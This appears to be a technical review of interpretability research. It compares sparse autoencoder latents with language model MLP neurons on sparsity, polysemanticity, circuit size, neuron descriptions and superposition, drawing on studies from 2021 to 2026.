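| | 4,000 latents, L0 = 40 | 65,000 latents, L0 = 40 | 65,000 latents, L0 = 160 | 65,000 latents, L0 = 640 |
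|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters for which the latent is active on at least half the tokens | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| Tokens activating the latent that start with the right letter | 58% | 80% | 42% | 16% |
| Letter's tokens on which only a narrower latent is active | 2% | 35% | 4% | 0% |

In the larger dictionary, an L0 of 40 gives latents that are fairly pure but miss many of the tokens that start with their letter. At 640, absorption disappears but the latents mix many letters. At 160, latents cover about one letter each, but more than half of their activity is on tokens that don't start with that letter. Some of this apparent impurity comes from the choice of concept, because many latents seem to detect a letter near the start of a token. The latent for "b", for example, also responds to "getBean" and "listBox".

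The study does not compare the first and last columns, but the average latent is active on about 1% of inputs in both, with an L0 of 40 among 4,000 latents in the first and 640 among 65,000 in the last. The chosen latents cover 1.0 letters in one case and 8.9 in the other, so average lifetime activity does not determine how many features a latent mixes.

The letter count also has a weakness, because it can make a latent with one simple meaning appear to respond to much of the alphabet. For example, a latent that detected a space at the start of a token would be active on a large share of the tokens for nearly every letter.

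Setting L0 too low or too high is likely to cause problems. If L0 is lower than the number of features present, the autoencoder must omit or merge features. If L0 is much higher, little pressure remains to choose the code (1, 0, 0) over (1.5, 0.5, 0.5). *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff* cites a 2025 paper by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, *Sparse but Wrong*, according to whose subtitle an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. It also credits them with showing that monosemantic autoencoders can look worse on the usual comparison of L0 and error. Someone who picks the autoencoder with the best balance of L0 and error may therefore pick one that merges features.

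*A Geometric View* uses artificial data to show that concepts can become hard to tell apart when L0, the number of latents active per input, is very low. It describes each concept by the set of latents active on all its examples. With about two latents active per input, 76% of concepts in top-k autoencoders shared a description with another concept. With about 64 active, 73% had a description that included no other whole concept. These figures are for combinations of latents, and single latents could still be broad even when their combinations were precise.

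### The case for sparsity as a proxy

Sparsity is still a useful but limited guide to whether a unit means one thing. It is easy to measure without labels, and it rules out some mixtures of features. A latent active on 0.1% of tokens cannot be responding to most occurrences of two common features, although it could respond to two rare ones.

Bricken and colleagues describe a successful case in detail, a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The neuron whose activity correlates most with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. In this case, a sparser code separated something that was almost invisible in individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues chose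 the example partly because it was easy to check, so it doesn't show how common such separation is.

Fereidouni and colleagues measured how much the most active units for different concepts overlap. For four parts of speech, the overlap fell from about 38% in Gemma-2-2B to about 18% in an autoencoder with 16,000 latents. An autoencoder with 65,000 latents had even less overlap on all five of their data sets, though part of this further drop would occur by chance in any larger layer.

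Their comparisons between dictionaries of the same size are a better test of sparsity. The table gives the separability score for a set of news articles on four topics. The score is high if a latent's activity differs clearly between concepts.

| Units | L0 | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.37 |
| 16,000 latents | 285 | 0.57 |
| 16,000 latents | 116 | 0.65 |
| 65,000 latents | 197 | 0.63 |
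| 65,000 latents | 93 | 0.71 |

The sparser dictionary scored higher in both pairs, on this data set and on each of the other four. But some of this advantage may come from the scoring rule, which gives a latent the maximum score of 1 if all its activity belongs to one concept. A latent active on only two randomly chosen articles would meet that condition a quarter of the time, and one active on a single article always would. Sparser dictionaries probably have more latents that are active on so few articles.

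The experiments on removing concepts avoid this problem, and their results are less favourable to sparsity. Fereidouni and colleagues report how selectively two methods of partial suppression removed a concept, measured by both accuracy and confidence. Between dictionaries of equal size, the less sparse one (with the higher L0) was more selective in 27 of 40 comparisons. The sparser one usually did less damage to the model's general ability to predict text, raising perplexity less in 17 of 20 comparisons. A lower L0 consistently improved the separability score but did not consistently improve control over a concept.

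*A Geometric View* found a clearer benefit of sparsity for image classes and restaurant reviews. Autoencoders with a higher L0 had to combine more latents to reach their best performance at picking out a concept, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.82. But sparse latents are not always easy to describe. In a random sample of latents from 36 Gemma-2-2B autoencoders, a typical latent was active on well under 1% of tokens. A language model proposed a rule for 79% of the sample, but only 26% of the sample had a rule that worked on new tokens. The study presented each token without its context, so it may have missed latents that depend on the surrounding text.

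Arora and colleagues report that a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents, so the original neurons are a stronger alternative than advocates of autoencoders usually assume.

### Dense latents that can be interpreted

Fereidouni and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sun and colleagues titled *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. If latents that are active on a large share of inputs are features rather than failures of training, a latent does not have to be sparse to have a single meaning. A penalty on activity favors splitting a common feature among narrower latents, even if the language model represents it as a single feature.

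*A Geometric View* includes a moderate example from the dictionary with 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40. One latent was active on about 7% of the study's tokens, several times the average for that dictionary, and 88% of those tokens contained the letter "m".

Even so, broad latents in that study were usually harder to interpret. The researchers looked for pairs in which a narrow latent was a special case of a broader one, such as a latent for Reuters and one for news media. They then tested this relationship on new tokens, and 70% of pairs passed when the broader latent was active on less than 1% of tokens, compared with only 3% when it was active on more than 10%. High activity is therefore a reason to examine a latent more closely, but not enough to reject it.

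### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Even a dictionary of sparse, clearly interpretable latents might reveal little about the language model. *A Geometric View* cites a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so interpretable latents in it must reflect structure already in the text. For example, a random network still responds differently to different tokens, so an autoencoder could learn a latent for one frequent token even though the network makes no use of it.

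Bricken and colleagues recognise that their latents could describe the training data without playing a role in the model. In a second language model with different initial weights, they found a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic latent. This shows that the method is consistent, but the match could still come from the data, because both models learned from the same text. They got stronger evidence by setting the Arabic latent to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The model was therefore using what the latent represented.

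## How sparse and how polysemantic are the neurons of current language models?

By 2023 many interpretability researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons in language models and were training sparse autoencoders instead. In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons. They report that a model depends on a small share of its neurons at a time, and that most neurons are easier to describe than earlier work suggested. The evidence on sparsity is stronger than the evidence on whether each neuron responds to related things.

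Most of this work concerns a newer kind of neuron. In models such as Llama and Qwen, each MLP neuron takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x).

Here x is the neuron's input, g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which leaves large positive values nearly unchanged but brings large negative ones close to zero. SiLU(g·x) therefore acts as a gate on u·x. If g·x is 4, the activity a is 7.9 when u·x is 2 and −7.9 when u·x is −2. If g·x is −4, the gate is nearly closed, and the magnitude of a is only about 0.14 for either value of u·x.

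The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed list of output weights. Strong negative activity adds the opposite of what strong positive activity adds, so researchers often study the two signs, or poles, separately. The distinction matters little in GPT-2 and similar older models, because their activation function, GELU, never falls below −0.17.

### Circuits for a single task

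A circuit is a set of units that can produce some behaviour of a model more or less on its own. Arora and colleagues compared circuits of neurons with circuits of autoencoder latents in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like".

They ranked the units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top k and fixed all the others at their average activity. If m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, then

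faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing),

where "nothing" means that every unit stays at its average. Suppose m is 5 in the full model, 1 with nothing and 4.8 with only the circuit. The faithfulness is then 3.8/4, or 0.95. For a second score, completeness, Arora and colleagues fixed the circuit and let everything else vary. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it helps.

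A circuit of about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to perfect on both scores, so circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of latents.

Earlier comparisons had favoured latents, and Arora and colleagues attribute this to two choices. One was that researchers had usually represented the MLP layer by its output, the sum of all the a × w terms. That output lies in the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary, and a single active neuron typically changes nearly all of its 4,096 coordinates. A circuit that needs one neuron may therefore need thousands of output coordinates. Using the neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

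The other choice was how to estimate a unit's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves each activation in small steps from its value in a contrasting sentence ("The parent") to its value in the original ("The parents") and adds up the effects on m. Its estimates are noisy in deep networks, so Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations and needs one backward pass instead of ten. The switch closed the remaining gap between neurons and latents. They tested the chosen circuits on the original model, so errors in the approximation could only have made the circuits look worse.

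Neurons also have the advantage of representing a layer's activations exactly. An autoencoder reconstructs them with some error, and the comparison allowed circuits of latents to include that error as an extra unit that nobody can interpret.

These circuits explain one contrast in short, formulaic sentences. The 200 neurons account for the difference between a singular and a plural verb, but they don't have to account for the rest of the prediction, such as the fact that a verb should come next, if the average activities already do.

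### How many neurons a whole prediction needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) tested the whole prediction on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. One additional expert, the shared expert, processes every token.

For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2 nats, that increase would have lowered the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%.

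That increase is small on average, but it could be concentrated on a few tokens. If the whole increase in this example fell on 1% of tokens, the loss on each of them would rise by 5.8 nats, and the model would give the correct token about 1/330 of its former probability. Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity varies between tasks, which is a reason to expect some unevenness.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined whether the result holds for other models. It measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons, and six were mixtures of experts.

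The group also recalculated the Goodfire figure, because Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. Counting the shared expert's neurons as kept raises the share from 7.8% to about 18%, which fits a shared expert of about 500 neurons ((320 + 500)/(4,096 + 500) = 18%). When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, including those in the shared expert, 12% were enough for the same loss. All three percentages leave out the experts the router did not choose. The model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters on any token, so counting its idle neurons would make the share much lower.

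### Share and number

In all four dense families, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
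| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both trends are possible because the total number of neurons grows faster than the share shrinks. The Gemma 3 figures imply about 37,000 neurons in the smallest model and 1.33 million in the largest, 36 times as many. Multiplying 36 by 21.5/37.9 gives the roughly twentyfold increase.

Some of that increase comes from depth. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number needed per layer grows only about sixfold, from about 780 to 4,600. inneratom-ai likewise attribute most of the increase between two mixture-of-experts Granite models to the extra layers.

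The share of neurons needed per token is the better guide to how selective neurons are because, in any response matrix, its average equals the average share of tokens for which a neuron is needed. On average, a neuron is therefore needed for 38% of tokens in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest. The largest model's neurons are more selective, but still far less so than a typical autoencoder latent, which is active on well under 1% of tokens. No narrow topic occurs in a fifth of all tokens, so a neuron needed that often must also do something else or contribute through weak activity. Some neurons may always be needed and many others only seldom, which the average would not show.

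Explaining a prediction for a single token, neuron by neuron, would take about 14,000 terms for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 286,000 for the largest. By this standard the larger model is harder to understand, even if each of its neurons has a clear meaning. The increase is therefore compatible with mostly monosemantic neurons, despite the title of the post.

The finding of 200 neurons in the verb circuits is consistent with these counts. A model may need a few hundred neurons to choose between "is" and "are" and tens of thousands to produce probabilities for every possible next token.

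Gurnee and colleagues had already linked model size to sparsity in 2023, but they measured sparsity by how few neurons a linear probe needs to detect a given feature. Across seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, probes needed fewer neurons in larger models on average. Some features gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, while others split into finer features, and many did not change or changed erratically.

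Expert neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when researchers measure each neuron on the tokens that the router sends to it. If a router sends only names of animals to one expert, even a neuron that would respond to half of all words will appear to respond only to animals. When inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups in two such models with groups from k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the identity of the token.

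### One main job for each pole

The best-known claim about how related a neuron's jobs are comes from Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the cat and car neuron famous. The essay estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

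Cammarata says these numbers are rough and depend on several choices, including how weak an activation can be and still count, which layers to sample, and what to regard as one thing. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In Cammarata's experience, counting weak activations adds related things more often than it makes a neuron unintelligible. In small samples of strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

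Errors can also make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is. One tool attributed several unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

Neurons look considerably less polysemantic when their poles are counted separately. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. The two jobs may be unrelated. If one pole responded to the *Titanic* and the other to Portuguese, each pole would count as having one main job, but the neuron would count as polysemantic under a measure that ignored the sign.

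Separating the poles makes sense because later layers receive w in one case and −w in the other, so they can distinguish the two roles. They cannot do this with a neuron that gives the same response to cats and cars. But the 90% is a share of poles, so it is not directly comparable with older figures for whole neurons.

### Growth by association

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing, then comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated.

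When a neuron's responses form a chain of small steps, average pairwise similarity makes the neuron look more polysemantic as the chain gets longer. Suppose each response has a similarity of 0.8 to its neighbours and 0.1 to every other response, and all the responses are equally strong. The relatedness R is then 0.57 for a chain of three and 0.24 for a chain of ten. A clustering method that merges any two groups with one close link would put all ten responses together, while one that requires every pair to be similar would split them up.

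Describing a neuron's responses as a chain explains how they came to share the neuron, but the first and last responses in the chain may still be unrelated. Someone who sees the neuron fire still has to work out whether the text contains "iy" or a phrase about home repairs.

Plausible links are also easy to find after the fact, since a few steps of association can connect almost any two ideas. The order in which a neuron acquires its responses is stronger evidence. If it learns "iy", then "diy", then the full phrase, the intermediate step helped lead to the final response. If two features had collided at initialisation, as in one of the toy models, both would appear on the neuron without an intermediate response linking them. Cammarata has followed neurons through training and reports that the pattern of offshoots holds in every case so far. This supports the idea, but the essay is informal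 and presents it as a working hypothesis.

### The image models revisited

The essay also reinterprets the evidence from InceptionV1 that first persuaded many researchers of superposition. In a circuit that Olah and Cammarata found in 2019, a car neuron feeds into several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. *Zoom In* presented this as the network storing "car" in spare capacity on the dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

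That account requires some later part of the network to use the combination. If "car" adds a little activity to each of five dog neurons, a later neuron could detect cars by summing the five, since a typical dog would excite only some of them. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination, and regards the connections as ordinary generalisation and composition. According to the essay, nobody has published a second circuit of this shape, to its author's knowledge. The best-known example was therefore weak evidence of superposition in real networks, although this does not rule out superposition elsewhere.

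Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, adding architectural improvements that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the new versions' last layer were. Cammarata concludes that the original's later layers were hard to interpret because they had learned poorly, and that weak interpretability tools made the problem worse.

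This comparison is better controlled than any between an old language model and a new one, and it is evidence against the simple view that too few neurons caused the mixing. A shortage could still have contributed. For instance, if an architecture lets information bypass a layer, that layer's neurons don't have to pass it on, so the same number of neurons has less to represent.

The new networks stayed interpretable across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. Toy models of superposition behave differently when neurons are scarce, but their features are independent numbers that don't belong to broader categories. With real images, a network can merge similar categories, such as sedans and sports cars, before it has to merge dissimilar ones, such as cars and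 cats.

When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, the neurons in the deep layers were again hard to interpret. Even the least interpretable of them had come to respond to related features rather than arbitrary combinations.

### Grouping a neuron's roles

Tigges and colleagues define relatedness by what a neuron does in the network. They trace which earlier neurons cause it to fire on particular inputs and which later neurons use its output. They then cluster these small circuits, and each cluster is a "mode". A neuron that fires on weather reports and oven recipes could have a single mode if both kinds of text lead it to promote the word "degrees" through the same later neurons. A neuron could also have two modes for the same topic if later layers used its output in two ways.

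Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either one mode or one mode with overwhelmingly more causal influence than the others. Neurons with several important modes had few enough to list. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same three letters, and Colorado has tornadoes, so whether these modes are related depends on the standard of similarity.

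Grouping by role is close to the proposal in *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* that a unit should correspond to a single causally relevant variable. Grouping by role needs no outside judge of meaning, but a clustering method still needs a rule for when two circuits are alike, and a looser rule would produce fewer modes. A neuron with one dominant mode can also have many minor ones, because "overwhelmingly significant" refers to influence, not the range of inputs.

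Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activity is extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Descriptions of neurons also predict strong activations best. These findings partly justify judging neurons by their strongest responses.

### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on a neuron and write a summary describing it. They then gave the summary to another model and tested it in several ways.

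In the detection test, the model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the non-activating passages were random text. If half the passages activate the neuron, and the description causes no false alarms and covers a fraction c of the activating passages, the accuracy is (1 + c)/2, so 95% accuracy means the description covers 90% of them. The description could therefore miss a second kind of text that rarely activates the neuron. As in Zhang and Wang's ranking test, a description that lists unrelated kinds of text can still score well.

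The simulation test is more demanding because it checks whether a description is good enough to stand in for the neuron. The model predicts the neuron's activity token by token in passages where that activity is high. Tigges and colleagues replace the neuron's real activity with these predictions and measure how much of the damage from removing the neuron this repairs. The simulated activity repaired 73% of the repairable damage. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement could undo 0.008 of that, the simulation would undo about 0.006.

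In a third test, the model wrote new text from the description. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions evidently captured something that activates the neurons, but text written to maximize activation will tend to explore what a neuron mainly responds to and ignore the rest. All these results also depend on which texts the researchers sampled. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this objection.

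### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron's effect is always a multiple of the same output weights, whatever makes it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore judge neurons by what they contribute to the output. They report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

To read w, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which other Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens estimates which words a pattern in the residual stream makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. Its central ingredient for each layer is a matrix

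J = average of ∂h′/∂h,

where h is the residual stream at that layer and h′ is the residual stream at the final layer. Each entry of ∂h′/∂h shows how much a small change in one coordinate of h changes one coordinate of h′. The average covers a thousand prompts, all positions in the text, and the effects on the same position and every later one. To read a pattern, researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's usual final step, which turns the residual stream into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description.

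Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions, and the final step read "boat" from the first and "John" from the second. If the later layers, on average, turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9), then a neuron that writes (1, 0) mainly promotes "John". The logit lens, an older method, leaves out this transformation and would give "boat".

Shone and Dunlap give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 adds "John" both when the model is recalling the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is recalling who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activity is negative, so it adds −w. An automated description of the inputs that activate it does not mention John.

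This neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, since password crackers and evangelists have little in common, but its output has a single function, which is to promote the name "John". It resembles the imagined neuron for words that begin with "st", whose responses were related in spelling but not in meaning. The John neuron is easy to read as a sign of which token the model will produce, but finding out whether the model is processing computer security or scripture requires looking at other neurons.

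The 1% therefore measures something different from the older metrics of polysemanticity, since a neuron that fires for unrelated inputs but adds one concept would not count as mixed. It is also a share of cases, each presumably one neuron on one input, not of neurons. Shone and Dunlap did not test the largest Gemma 3 model, but if the 1% held for every neuron that model needs for a token, nearly 3,000 neurons would still make mixed contributions to that token.

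The lens describes everything by single tokens, so it may miss a function that no single token can describe. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that readings from roughly the first third of a model are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Barez and colleagues report that readings from the last layers collapse towards the model's immediate output. Some text positions also add noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced this noise by computing a separate matrix for each cluster of activations and learning how much weight to give each one. These faults could hide a second concept or produce a spurious one.

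Besides using the lens, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can thus be widely distributed without the neurons involved being polysemantic. By contrast, each of Gurnee and colleagues' "social security" neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used their interpretations of neurons for practical tasks such as detecting harmful text.

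### Why the 2023 results looked so different

Two results from 2023 had made neurons look almost impossible to interpret. Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their small one-layer model on a scale of 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to Cammarata, about 1.7% of them were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

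| Year and study | What the researchers judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, Elhage and colleagues | Strongest activations of neurons in ordinary models | About 35% fit one rule |
| 2023, Bricken and colleagues | Neurons of a one-layer model, on a 14-point scale | Median of 0 |
| 2023, OpenAI project | Automated explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons | About 1.7% interpretable |
| 2026, Cammarata | Main job of each pole in Qwen3-32B | About 90% have one |
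| 2026, Tigges and colleagues | Roles of each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Most have one, or one that dominates |
| 2026, Shone and Dunlap | Concepts that a neuron adds to the output | Two unrelated ones in about 1% of cases or fewer |

Gurnee and colleagues found seemingly dedicated neurons mainly in the middle layers of language models, and estimated that the first quarter of the layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model, which has no middle layers, so its neurons may be most like the early neurons of a large model. Their results, even if correct, may therefore reveal little about the other layers.

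The tools for explaining neurons have also improved. In 2023, a language model wrote an explanation of a neuron from a handful of examples. Agents can now form a hypothesis, test it on new text and revise it. Tracing a neuron's effects can reveal a function that no list of activating passages shows, as with the neurons for "John" and "boat".

The definition of a readable neuron has also become broader. Cammarata splits each neuron into two poles, gives most weight to strong activations and accepts related offshoots. Tigges and colleagues group inputs by role, and Shone and Dunlap look at outputs. Different criteria may also explain part of the gap between the two oldest results in the table, because the 2022 raters looked only at strong activations, while Bricken and colleagues also covered weaker ones.

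The 2022 raters also focused on strong activations, so that focus cannot explain the whole rise from 35% to 90%. The rest must come from the models, the tools and the tolerance for offshoots, but these figures do not show how much each contributed. The retrained InceptionV1 suggests that the model can matter a great deal, at least for images. There is good evidence that current neurons have far more describable structure than the 2023 scores implied, but weaker evidence that 90% of them have one meaning in the sense that the earlier researchers intended.

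### Is there superposition in the neurons?

If most neurons have one job, the MLP layers may not be in superposition at all. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues for this view. The claim concerns well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with room to spare would not need superposition anyway. Linsefors does expect something like superposition in the residual stream, and gives four reasons for the difference:

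- Superposition in every part of a network would cause too much interference.
- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
- Correcting the errors would probably cost more than it saved.
- VPD, a method from Goodfire that splits a model's weights into simpler components, finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons writing to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so the stream has to compress their outputs. There are 112 output directions for every dimension, and they cannot all be at right angles. As a rough estimate, if 100 features of equal strength are active and their directions are random, the reading of any one feature picks up noise with a standard deviation of about √(100/4,096), or 16% of a feature's strength. If the neurons also stored their features in superposition, they would add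 noise to inputs that are already noisy.

The evidence from VPD is more direct, but it depends on the method finding every component. A component that matters only for very rare text could look inactive, just as a neuron that fires only on a very rare word can look dead.

One objection is that large models seem to know more facts than they have neurons, which was the basis of Gurnee and colleagues' estimate for GPT-3. A possible reply is that if a fact depends on a combination of neurons for related concepts, as Shone and Dunlap found, facts can outnumber neurons without any neuron serving unrelated features. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, so a model could not necessarily store an arbitrary fact in each.

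Even if Linsefors is right, the neurons could still be polysemantic, because superposition and polysemanticity are distinct, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe neurons as polysemantic, with each one contributing to several features depending on the context. They also identify a problem that would remain if every unit had a perfectly clear meaning. Units connect through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are units, so two units that never interact on real text can still have a strong connection in the weights. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights, and researchers would still have to separate them from the connections the model uses. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found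 that many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together.

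## What can these measures tell us about what a unit means?

Sparsity and relatedness describe a unit's responses, but researchers usually want to know what the unit represents or what it does in the network. They may infer that a rarely active unit has a specific meaning, or that a unit has a single meaning if its triggers (the inputs that strongly activate it) are related. They may also infer a unit's function from its triggers, or explain the whole network by the meanings of its units.

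### From rare activity to a specific meaning

How often a unit is active rules out some meanings. A unit that is active on a fraction p of inputs can detect at most p/q of the occurrences of a feature present in a larger fraction q. Suppose a latent is active on 0.01% of tokens and 3% of tokens are people's names. The latent misses at least 299 of every 300 names, so it can't be a general detector of names.

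The same comparison can show that a description is incomplete. If the unit is active more often than the feature occurs (p > q), at least a fraction 1 − q/p of its active inputs must lack the feature. For example, if "Socrates" makes up only 0.004% of tokens, at least 60% of the tokens that activate this latent are not "Socrates". A researcher whose examples all mentioned Socrates would then know to look for other inputs that activate it.

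Sparsity is most informative in combination with an example. If a latent responds to "Socrates", it could represent Socrates, Greek philosophers, philosophers in general or all people. Each of these is more common than the last, so how often the latent is active helps to show which one it represents. But this rate can't rule out meanings outside this series, such as "Socrates or Los Angeles", because a latent that responds to two rare things is still rarely active.

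A low rate of activity is evidence that a unit has a specific meaning only if the two tend to go together in that kind of unit. They do to some extent in autoencoders, whose broadest latents are usually the hardest to interpret. In the toy models of superposition, however, rarer features made neurons both sparser and more polysemantic.

A unit does not have to be sparse for researchers to interpret it. *do we need sparsity afterall* describes an exploratory project of about 20 hours on the neurons of Gemma-2-2B. The project selected neurons with a large causal effect on the output and compared their activity across prompts. This often revealed roles, such as keeping track of an entity, that were not visible in the full population. Selecting neurons by their effects thus partly replaced the sparse autoencoder that researchers usually use, though the project was too small to show how widely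 this applies.

### From related triggers to a single meaning

A unit's triggers can look closely related just because the researcher has examined only one kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an early language model from Google. They gave the model sentences from several sources and examined those that most strongly activated unit 221 in its last layer.

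| Source | What the strongest sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | A character takes something out of a pocket or bag |

Someone who used only one of these sources would have had a clear but misleading idea of what the unit detects. A measure of relatedness calculated from only one source would be misleading in the same way. Suppose the ten sentences from each source that activate the unit most strongly have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and 0.1 to those from the other sources. If all the activations are equally strong, the relatedness R is 0.8 within each source but only 0.32 for all 30 sentences together.

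Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences that either strongly activated a unit or were chosen at random, without telling them which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the activating sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the patterns usually changed with the source of the text, and units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions in the model's activity space, about the same rate as for units.

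Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activity space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from one collection to the next. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the ten furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. Finally, some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others, at rates from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

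The evidence that the patterns come mainly from neighbouring sentences is not very strong. The score for this effect was significantly higher for units with a pattern than for units without one, but the averages were only 0.026 and 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A unit's strongest activations in one collection of texts may be only moderate by the standards of another. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a unit's ten strongest activations in two collections, the ranges did not overlap in 62% of cases. Pooling the texts and reading the top ten would therefore often hide the pattern from one collection completely. It is safer to read the strongest examples from each collection separately.

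The study is weaker evidence against interpreting individual neurons in current models than it may seem. Its units are coordinates of BERT's residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary, rather than hidden units of an MLP layer. This may be why random directions produced equally clear patterns.

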